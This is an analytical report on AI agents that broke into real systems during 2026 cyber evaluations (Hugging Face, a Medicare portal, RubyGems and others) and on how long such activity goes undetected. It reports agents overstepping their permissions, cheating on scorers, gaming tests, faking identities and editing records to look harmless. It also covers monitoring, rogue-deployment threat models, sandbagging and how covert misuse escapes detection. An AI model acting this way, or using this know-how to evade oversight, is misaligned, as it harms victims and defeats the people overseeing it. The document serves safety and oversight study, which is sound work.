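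| 12 July | At about 01:30, many of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

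Most of these dates are from OpenAI's report. The times of day are from Wijk and colleagues, who reconstructed them and warn that they may be slightly off. The two reports differ on the credentials. OpenAI says the agent found 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked.

Accounts of how long the attack lasted range from a weekend to five days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the attacker had moved through the company's systems "over a weekend". On 27 July the company published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In a passage that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company counts "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". The same passage dates the first recovered action to 02:28 on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half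 days later. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives four days in a press release (2026). The programmer Simon Willison, counting from 8 July, gives five in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026).

Most of the disagreement is over whether to include the time the agents spent preparing on other companies' machines. Hugging Face could hardly have noticed that stage, so two and a half days is the fairest measure of how long the agents were inside. The company published its disclosure on a Thursday and dated the detection only to "earlier this week". It probably detected the attack that Monday, when it shut the agents out.

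OpenAI took much longer. Its agents reached the internet on 8 July, and it discovered twelve days later that they had probably attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and reported them so that Hugging Face could replace them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack.

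### The agents' mistakes

The fullest account of the response is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), for which Hugging Face's own responders described the incident first-hand. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote it, summarised it for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. According to Lee, the responders had to work through more than 17,000 events "polluted with agent monologues" and mixed with benchmark code that looked like rootkits, the programs intruders use to conceal themselves. Some of the evidence was invented. The alliance now advises companies to prepare for "hallucinated artifacts at scale".

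Invented evidence makes it easier to notice that something is wrong, but harder to tell what. Hugging Face's staff couldn't distinguish the benchmark code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure. The agents' incoherent output increased their risk of exposure and also made the attack more expensive for Hugging Face.

The agents also kept trying after failures. Lee writes that an attacker of this kind "does not tire of failed attempts". Hugging Face writes in its timeline, in a passage Willison quotes, that AI agents increase "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". The company later pieced together about 17,600 actions from logs the agents had left on an outside machine, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. Many of the actions worked, and the company reconstructed them only afterwards, so neither number is a count of errors or alarms.

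The agents were careless to leave those logs, and they hid their origin poorly in other ways. A day before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, some of them tried to open Hugging Face accounts from an OpenAI server, and Hugging Face rejected them as bots. These visible errors linked the agents to OpenAI, but there is no sign that anyone followed them up. Hugging Face's investigators later found the name of OpenAI's software server in their evidence, along with the storage account in which OpenAI had found the credentials.

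When Hugging Face shut the agents out, some of them misread what had happened. One got an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance, and decided to wait until it recovered. Another thought about obtaining a new access token. A third realised that its credential no longer worked and told the others. In the passages that Wijk and colleagues quote, none of the three considers that people might have discovered the attack, although being shut out was a fairly strong sign that they had.

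The agents did regard one kind of slip as fatal. They called an agent "poisoned" if the flag had appeared in its record too early, because they thought the scorer would disqualify it for that alone. Although this mistake was well defined and the agents warned newcomers about it, some still poisoned themselves by accident. One did so with a search that the system logged, and noticed only afterwards.

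### How far the noise protected anyone

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and its disclosure says that correlating several signals revealed the attack. Lee's SANS article adds that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for investigation. Neither account says how many of the signals came from the agents' mistakes and how many from their successful actions.

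By the time Hugging Face responded, the agents had run commands on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines. OpenAI says the agents went from a single server to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. The last action Hugging Face recovered came about 46 hours after the agents' first command there. Most of that time fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

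Accounts also differ on whose data the agents took. Lee reports that Hugging Face said the agents took no user data. But *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a statement that they accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI's report describes an agent downloading a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

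Detection also came too late to stop most of the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places about 94% of the recovered actions before 13 July. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. The remaining agents were also losing interest, because they had found nothing useful about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems.

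These daily totals give a very rough estimate of the footprint risk. About 12,700 of the agents' recovered actions date from 11 July onwards, and Hugging Face detected the agents once. At a risk of one in 12,700 per action, an agent would take fifty actions unnoticed 99.6% of the time. If the true risk were five times as high, the figure would still be 98%. A single case can't establish a rate, and some of these actions were on outside machines that Hugging Face couldn't see. Still, the estimate suggests that a short act of covert misuse could have gone unnoticed there without great care, while a campaign of thousands of actions ran a serious risk of detection.

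OpenAI had more chances to notice the agents' activity but made less use of them. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but the staff who investigated let the test continue. Because nobody stopped the agents, *v* in the retry model was effectively zero, even though their activity was plainly visible.

The server failure on 4 July is the incident's best example of a visible error stopping covert activity. The agents had overloaded the server they depended on. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and replaced it with a new server that had none of their messages. But the people in charge of the response hadn't understood how important the message board was. They allowed testing to resume three days after the failure, and within about a day new agents were exchanging messages again.

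After that, the volume of files didn't expose the agents. By 19 July, the part of the new server that held the message board contained about 20 million files and directories, most of them apparently left over from attempts to cheat. The alert that day instead concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls the failure to detect the attack "nothing short of negligence".

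OpenAI replies, in effect, that its commercial products have safeguards that the test lacked. It ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on some of the runs involved in the attack, and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it chose the runs knowing what had happened in them. If the result holds up, the agents went unnoticed for so long because hardly anyone was monitoring them, and a better-monitored system would have exposed the same behaviour quickly. The agents described their plans quite openly in their written reasoning, so even a simple check of that reasoning might have been enough to catch them.

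### What the group could do that one agent could not

Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One agent found the credentials and, a day later, a way to read Hugging Face's files. A second reproduced the result and posted it for the others. A third was the first to run commands on the servers. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part.

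Errors didn't compound as they would for a lone agent, because the group kept each success and usually lost only one agent's time with each failure. The group could also continue after a run ended. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

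Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. Several volunteered to shut down the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether a modified version would replace it. If it didn't, they would almost certainly fail their task. Other agents recruited those with little budget left and pressed them to take such risks. One recruiter argued that a poisoned agent had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others. Some of the recruits crashed or ended their own runs while sending back useful information, so the group could benefit from a dead end that would have finished a lone agent.

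But having many agents didn't help correct a mistake they all shared. Hundreds of them worked for days on the assumption that the scorer would read their records, and they never found out that this was wrong. Without that belief, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives is true of the break-in, but it is doubtful that they got what they wanted from it. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack produced little that helped to trick the scorer, and that many of the agents probably never got to submit an answer.

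Working as a group also left more traces. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, all on a server that belonged to the company they were disobeying. They duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict. They also impersonated one another, and eventually had to sign their messages. Because they relied on the same credentials and outside machine, Hugging Face could shut them all out at once.

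### Whether the agents were trying to hide

It isn't clear that these agents thought they needed to stay unnoticed. In some runs, agents altered parts of their own records, but whenever Wijk and colleagues saw them explain why, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI also found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. As with StealthBench, agents with a reason to hide might have been much less conspicuous.

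There were some signs of concealment at Hugging Face too. According to Willison's summary of the technical timeline, the agents cleaned up after themselves at the end. OpenAI's report says that one agent encrypted a private archive before putting it in a public dataset, although it could have done this to keep strangers from reading the archive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). But being careful not to cause damage doesn't show that the agent was trying to avoid discovery.

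It is just as unclear whether the agents meant the false evidence to mislead. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face described separating genuine effects from "decoy activity", which suggests that they did, but the company didn't yet know that the attackers were taking a benchmark. In a later summary for SANS, Lee writes that the agents fabricated evidence "without meaning to". That seems more likely, because agents working on ExploitGym would have been carrying benchmark code anyway.

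The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could remove confidential details, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The report may therefore make the attackers seem better organised than they were.

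The incident also tests only part of what a rogue deployment would have to do. OpenAI had started these agents and was paying for the computers they ran on, so they never had to find their own hardware or keep running when someone wanted to stop them. When their runs ended on 12 July, the attack lost most of its force.

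## How long unauthorised activity goes unnoticed

Hugging Face noticed its intruders after about two and a half days. In most of the other agent incidents that came to light in 2026, nobody noticed for weeks or months, and several victims found out only when an AI developer told them. The agents often made clumsy errors, but an error can stop covert misuse only if somebody notices it in time, so the length of the delay matters as much as the number of errors.

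### What happened and who found out

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 24 September |
| Anthropic's Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July, 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest incident | 30 July |
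| A Google Gemini model enters three companies | May | Late July, 7 to 13 weeks later | September |
| Agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) target real people | 25–28 July | 28 July, up to three days later | 4 August |

The agent in the Medicare case was an experimental OpenAI model without the full safeguards of the company's products. Its task was to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model found a way into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

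OpenAI discovered this in a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there first saw the message a day and a half later. They confirmed on 15 September that the flaw existed. OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. The company had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days, and somebody else could have used the same flaw in that time.

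In the email, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. When it sent the email, OpenAI evidently knew about the incident but not everything the agent had done. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model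 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found all three incidents, which involved six runs. It tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the incidents.

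Google's case also involved Irregular and an unintended internet connection. Gemini guessed a password at one company and entered two others with publicly exposed login details. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July. Google notified the companies but made no public announcement, on the grounds that the model had done no damage, and confirmed the incidents only when The Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google says Gemini stopped each time it realised it had broken into a real service. If the model's records show that it realised this, nobody acted on that evidence for about two months.

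### Errors that led nowhere

The Medicare agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, whose access controls kept it out, and then turned to Services Australia. According to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the system there also sent back refusals, but the agent found a way around them. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why the government's systems didn't detect the breach. In the retry model's terms, the visibility of these failures was close to zero, and after failing at one agency the agent lost only the time it took to try another.

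Mythos 5 also failed repeatedly before it published its package. It couldn't find a free phone number to register an account with, and then couldn't raise the money to pay for one. Nobody noticed these failures. PyPI, the public registry where the package appeared, removed it automatically after about an hour. By then the package had run on a security company's malware scanner and sent back credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get further into that company's systems. The removal didn't stop the agent, and Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

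An attack can be noticed quickly but not publicly traced to its source for months. On 11 May, agents began uploading hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a site where programmers share code written in the Ruby language. RubyGems' security team had spotted the attack by the next day, and the site closed registration for four days to stop it. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey) reports that nobody publicly connected the attack with OpenAI until 11 September, when a group of outside researchers did so and OpenAI confirmed it. During those four months, OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal.

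AISI's case had the shortest detection lag of the four in the table, although outsiders noticed some of the activity before AISI did. AISI was testing seven models on practice networks, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Two of the actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five.

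In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using false identities to pressure its maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that another user of the code-sharing site GitHub flagged the code as malicious. The maintainer refused to accept it. Although this is the clearest case of people noticing and rejecting an agent's activity, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and carried on. The incident lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*.

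The GitHub users could reject the code, but only AISI could switch the agent off. When an agent working for one company makes mistakes on another company's systems, the people who see them may not know whom to contact. AISI learned of the activity when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reading the agent's record within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

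### Why the discoveries came together

Most of these discoveries came in the weeks after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began its review in direct response to the disclosure, and OpenAI's review found the Medicare breach. The lags therefore reflect how long before the Hugging Face attack each incident happened more than how well anyone was monitoring. If that attack had come a month later, Anthropic would probably have taken a month longer to find its three cases.

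The cases are also not fully independent. Misconfigured tests from one supplier, Irregular, produced the Anthropic and Google incidents. OpenAI reported the same kind of problem with Irregular on 4 August, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), and Meta has disclosed one too. These incidents are closer to one failure of oversight affecting four developers than to four separate measurements of how long such failures last.

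Anthropic found its cases quickly once it looked, which is somewhat encouraging. If a company ran a similar search every week, and each search took a day and missed nothing, it would discover an incident four or five days after it happened, on average. That would be too late to stop an act that takes a few hours, but soon enough to change stolen passwords or warn a victim. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

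### What human correction is worth

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet it could see was real. It then convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It never reconsidered, and when real malware scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. A person reading along could have corrected the mistake by telling it that the internet was real.

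The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 did read Claude's output as it worked. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. According to Anthropic's full report, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, so the attackers had to validate all its claimed results carefully.

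That checking took the attackers little time. In Anthropic's reconstruction, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing findings that had taken Claude one to four hours to produce, and then decided whether to exploit them. The operator spent another five to twenty minutes approving which data to take. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so the operators may have done more checking elsewhere.

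A few minutes of review can make an agent much more likely to complete a long task correctly. Suppose an agent's only errors are steps it wrongly believes it has completed, and these make up 1% of its steps. Working alone, it gets every step of a fifty-step task right 61% of the time. Now suppose a person checks its work after every ten steps and makes it redo any stretch that contains an error. If the person catches every error, the agent always finishes correctly and needs only about 55 steps on average. If the person overlooks a fifth of the faulty stretches, the agent still finishes correctly about 90% of the time. To do as well without review, it would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 0.2%.

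The attackers could correct the AI's mistakes, for example by checking whether a password worked, but they couldn't control what the company supplying the model could see. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the attackers were running it on Anthropic's own model.

### How long human intruders stay hidden

For more than a decade, security companies have measured how long human intruders go undetected. The best-known figures come from M-Trends, a yearly report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant. Mandiant calls the time between a break-in and its detection the dwell time. The median dwell time in its investigations fell from 416 days in 2011 to 101 in 2017 and 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024.

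In 57% of the 2024 cases, victims first heard of the intrusion from an outside organisation, such as a police force, or from the attackers.

| How the victim found out, 2024 | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| From the attackers, usually in a ransom note | 5 days |
| From its own staff or systems | 10 days |
| From another outside organisation | 26 days |

Extortionists have to reveal an intrusion to get paid, so as extortion becomes more common, the median time to detection falls even if defenders are no better at spotting intruders who want to stay hidden. An AI agent secretly misusing its access is more like a spy than an extortionist, so the overall median of 11 days probably underestimates how long its activity would go unnoticed.

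If an intruder's risk of detection were constant and the median time to detection were 11 days, the chance of detection would be about 1.6% within six hours and 85% within a month. Defences that rarely catch a quick theft could therefore still make it very hard to keep a rogue deployment running.

The median detection times for human intruders are much shorter than the lags in the Medicare, Anthropic and Google cases, but this doesn't show that agents are stealthier. Many human intruders are still active, and still producing new evidence, when somebody finds them. The agents had mostly stopped before anyone noticed. No ransom note or continuing disruption alerted anyone, and the evidence remained in old records until someone had a reason to read them.

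### The cases nobody has found

All these figures leave out intrusions that are still undiscovered, which makes detection look faster and more common than it is. Suppose agents cause incidents at a steady rate throughout a year, and each incident has the same chance of being discovered every day, with a median time to discovery of six months. At the end of the year, only 46% of the incidents would be known. The median time to discovery among those would be about two and a half months, less than half the true figure, because the incidents that take longest to discover are the most likely to be missing.

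Some incidents may never come to light, and waiting longer doesn't correct for those. A method ecologists use to count animals could help estimate how many there are. Suppose a company's own review finds 12 incidents, outside researchers find 10, and five incidents are on both lists. The researchers found five of the company's 12, so if the two searches were independent, the researchers probably found about the same share of all incidents. That implies a total of about 24 (10 × 12/5), of which 17 are known and seven are not. In practice, the estimate would probably be too low, since both searches tend to find the most conspicuous cases.

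The record for 2026 appears incomplete. Outside researchers identified OpenAI's agents as the source of the RubyGems attack, and revealed that the agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki in May. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. AISI is auditing its earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time iTnews reported on the incident.

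The RubyGems researchers said OpenAI had not told the site that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations: either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. This matters for estimating detection lags, because in the second case OpenAI's monitoring might have worked well and only its disclosure failed. Between late July and September, Google likewise knew about its incidents but had not disclosed them. OpenAI may also have known about the wiki edits before it disclosed them, since Bueno Rebolledo and colleagues report that it kept them secret while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

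The 
published record is missing many of the quickest detections as well as the slowest, which biases it in the opposite direction. When a company's controls block an agent within seconds, there is often nothing to disclose and no victim to notify. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such cases there are. The published cases can show that long delays happen, but they can't be used to calculate the average delay or the detection rate.

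### Lags for agents that weren't hiding

The agents in most of these cases had no reason to hide anything. Claude generally believed it was attacking simulated companies, as the tests had asked it to. The RubyGems agents made their origin almost obvious. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that they put "OAI" in file names, as well as words such as "hack" and "evil". One agent described its own code as malicious in a comment. It still took four months for anyone to name the source publicly, and a more careful agent might have remained anonymous for longer.

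But trying to hide can also attract attention. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's tests is a partial exception among these cases, since it invented identities and altered its earlier activity when someone challenged it. Its use of an anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub set off AISI's alarm. An agent that connected to the internet in the ordinary way might have gone unnoticed for longer, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

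The test conditions probably also lengthened the lags. Developers had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and by Anthropic's own assessment, the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. That assessment concerns attacks on outside systems, which such safeguards are built to prevent. An agent that quietly misused access its employer had given it might look much more like one doing its job.

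However, the developers held complete records of what the agents did, often including the agents' written reasoning, and could search them months later. They might not have this advantage against an agent trying to deceive them. An agent that had moved to computers outside the developer's control would leave no such record, and investigators would have to rely on whatever traces the victims had kept.

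A long lag also doesn't mean that an agent could have stayed active for that long. The Medicare breach took place between about four and five in the morning, Australian time, and according to OpenAI's email, the model had not established continuing access. The breach went unnoticed for almost eight weeks, but the agent was no longer in the portal to make more mistakes. An agent that had stayed would have left more traces every day, giving Services Australia many more chances to find it.

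## Risk assessments that count on agents making visible mistakes

AI developers and outside evaluators have used agents' unreliability as evidence that serious covert misuse would probably fail. The broadest such assessment, METR's Frontier Risk Report, covers four weeks in February and March 2026. METR examined whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment, and how well that deployment would have withstood the companies' security and monitoring. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust.

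### Why METR thought a rogue deployment would not last

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and the model's unedited written reasoning, as well as confidential information about how the company used and monitored agents. METR then considered whether the agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at work that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours gives two examples of poor judgement in openly assigned work. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, and in four attempts it made nothing. Andon Labs put another AI in charge of a San Francisco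 shop, where it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

Agents were no better at hiding. Some disguised their actions in ways that made them more noticeable, and some gave incoherent excuses. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude. He wrote 32 plans for getting past the company's monitoring, 16 of which would work. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at identifying which ones.

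Poor planning limits an agent's chance of success, however well it carries out each step. Suppose half of the plans an agent considers would work, and it can't tell which. It will then pick a bad plan half the time, so its chance of success can't exceed 50%. If it has to make four such choices, the limit falls to about 6%. But a test with only 32 plans could miss a modest ability to tell good plans from bad, since a model that judged 60% of them correctly would typically get only three more right than one that was guessing.

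Rein got past the monitors with modest effort, but METR says they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. An AI model does much of its planning in written reasoning that its developer can read, and METR found that the most advanced models relied on this reasoning for hard tasks. An agent would therefore have to hide its plan even in the reasoning it uses to form that plan, which a human intruder doesn't have to do.

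Rein didn't think Anthropic's monitoring was very likely to catch any particular action. But an agent would need to take many actions to achieve much, and he estimated that people would discover it within a few days, or at most weeks. Suppose the company would find half of such agents within a week. If the daily risk of discovery were constant, 91% would remain undiscovered after the first day, but only 5% after a month. Rein also expected the company to find and reverse most of what the agent had done.

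His estimate applies to one company and assumes that its staff act on what they notice. OpenAI's staff noticed some of their agents' unauthorised activity in May, but the agents were still exchanging messages in July. If nobody responds, an estimate of a few weeks may be far too short.

A larger deployment would also have to stay hidden from investigators, who could compare several sets of records, where any inconsistency might reveal what the agent had done. METR concluded that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

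The companies had some influence over what METR published. Each company could redact its confidential information, and could have withdrawn silently before approving that information's release. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. This probably made the public account somewhat more favorable to the companies, but they had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

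### The register of 44 incidents

METR's evidence on motive came partly from cases in which agents had knowingly acted against their users' wishes. Agents often cheated on hard tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 incidents, and METR adds new ones as it finds them. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent went beyond what it was supposed to do. Twenty-five involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

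None of the agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from their logs. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if the companies had applied it. This supports the view that agents' misbehaviour is usually visible to anyone who looks for it.

But the register can include only incidents that somebody found, so it would omit any agent that had erased all the evidence. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents. The sources are also uneven. Twenty-one of the cases came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, perhaps only because Anthropic discloses more than its competitors.

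### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the stealth and awareness tests that Phuong and colleagues developed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* divides the argument into two claims. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm in secret only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both claims are true, the company doesn't need to prove that the model has good intentions.

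Requiring two abilities makes the argument stronger, because the tests would have to be wrong about both. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they missed a dangerous level of stealth and a 30% chance that they missed situational awareness. If these errors were independent, the chance of both would be only 6%. But a model that deliberately did badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could cause both errors and raise that chance to as much as 20%. The reviewers found no proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't sandbagging.

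Six reviewers worked on the case for about a day a week over three months. They judged that the stealth results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in actual use. They reached the same two verdicts on the awareness tests.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers considered this an intuitive analogy with little evidence behind it. AI systems can act faster than people and produce more work than people can check, and many copies may make the same mistake.

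In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. CrowdStrike's losses were well above the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, though Knight Capital's were below it. Both cases show that one action through a trusted system can cause great harm before anyone can respond, even if everyone notices it immediately. A safety case that relies on agents' poor stealth therefore offers little protection against acts of this kind. Both cases were accidents, however, so they don't show that an AI could cause such damage deliberately.

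The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm or specified what tools the model would have and who would oversee it. They couldn't tell whether the case covered a model working with a human attacker, who could correct its mistakes. The case also didn't specify what evidence would show that it no longer applied, although it relies on the model lacking many abilities that Google DeepMind is working to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sudden success on three awareness tests shows how quickly evidence that a model lacks an ability can go out of date.

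The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards they would expect for a decision to deploy a dangerous system. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for such a decision or meant it only as research. They praised the company for publishing its argument clearly enough to criticise, and thought the gaps reflected the state of the field.

### How Anthropic's argument has changed

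The clearest example of treating visible mistakes as a safeguard is Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The model often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It sometimes got simple arithmetic wrong, or tried to receive payments into accounts that didn't exist. Anthropic argued that if such a model attempted complex sabotage, it would "fail visibly often enough for us to notice a general tendency".

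A general tendency to misuse access is much easier to detect than a single act of misuse. Suppose people notice only one in a hundred failed attempts. If a company's agents make 300 failed attempts, there is a 95% chance that people notice at least one. The company can then look for others and add safeguards. But if agents attempt misuse only once or twice, relying on visible mistakes gives very little protection.

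Anthropic found its evidence strongly reassuring about harm that would require long, reliable and secret work, but less so about harm from one-off actions. This distinction is consistent with how errors compound over long tasks. Anthropic was least able to rule out a model leaking confidential information to damage the company, although it considered this danger the furthest from catastrophe.

Anthropic also considered whether Opus 4 was only pretending to be unreliable. It thought this very unlikely, because earlier models had been unreliable too. Opus 4's generation would have had to suddenly become reliable and start faking the mistakes earlier models had really made. Pretending would also have worked against Opus 4, because Anthropic gave unreliable models less work and less access.

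By April 2026, much of this argument no longer applied. In a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model might be able to perform every task its risk scenarios required if it was unmonitored, had enough computing power, and could try again after failing. The company therefore stopped relying on most limits to the model's abilities, but it still relied on the model's difficulty in working secretly and reliably without repeated attempts.

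One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, gives an agent an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it must complete without a monitor noticing. In runs with long written reasoning, earlier models succeeded undetected about 0% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 3.8% of the time. At that rate, an agent whose failures went unnoticed would need about 18 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

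Anthropic pointed out that the test may be too hard, because the instructions contain the secret. An agent with a goal of its own might be less likely to mention it. But Mythos Preview also failed to keep a password secret in long conversations, as did the other recent models Anthropic tested.

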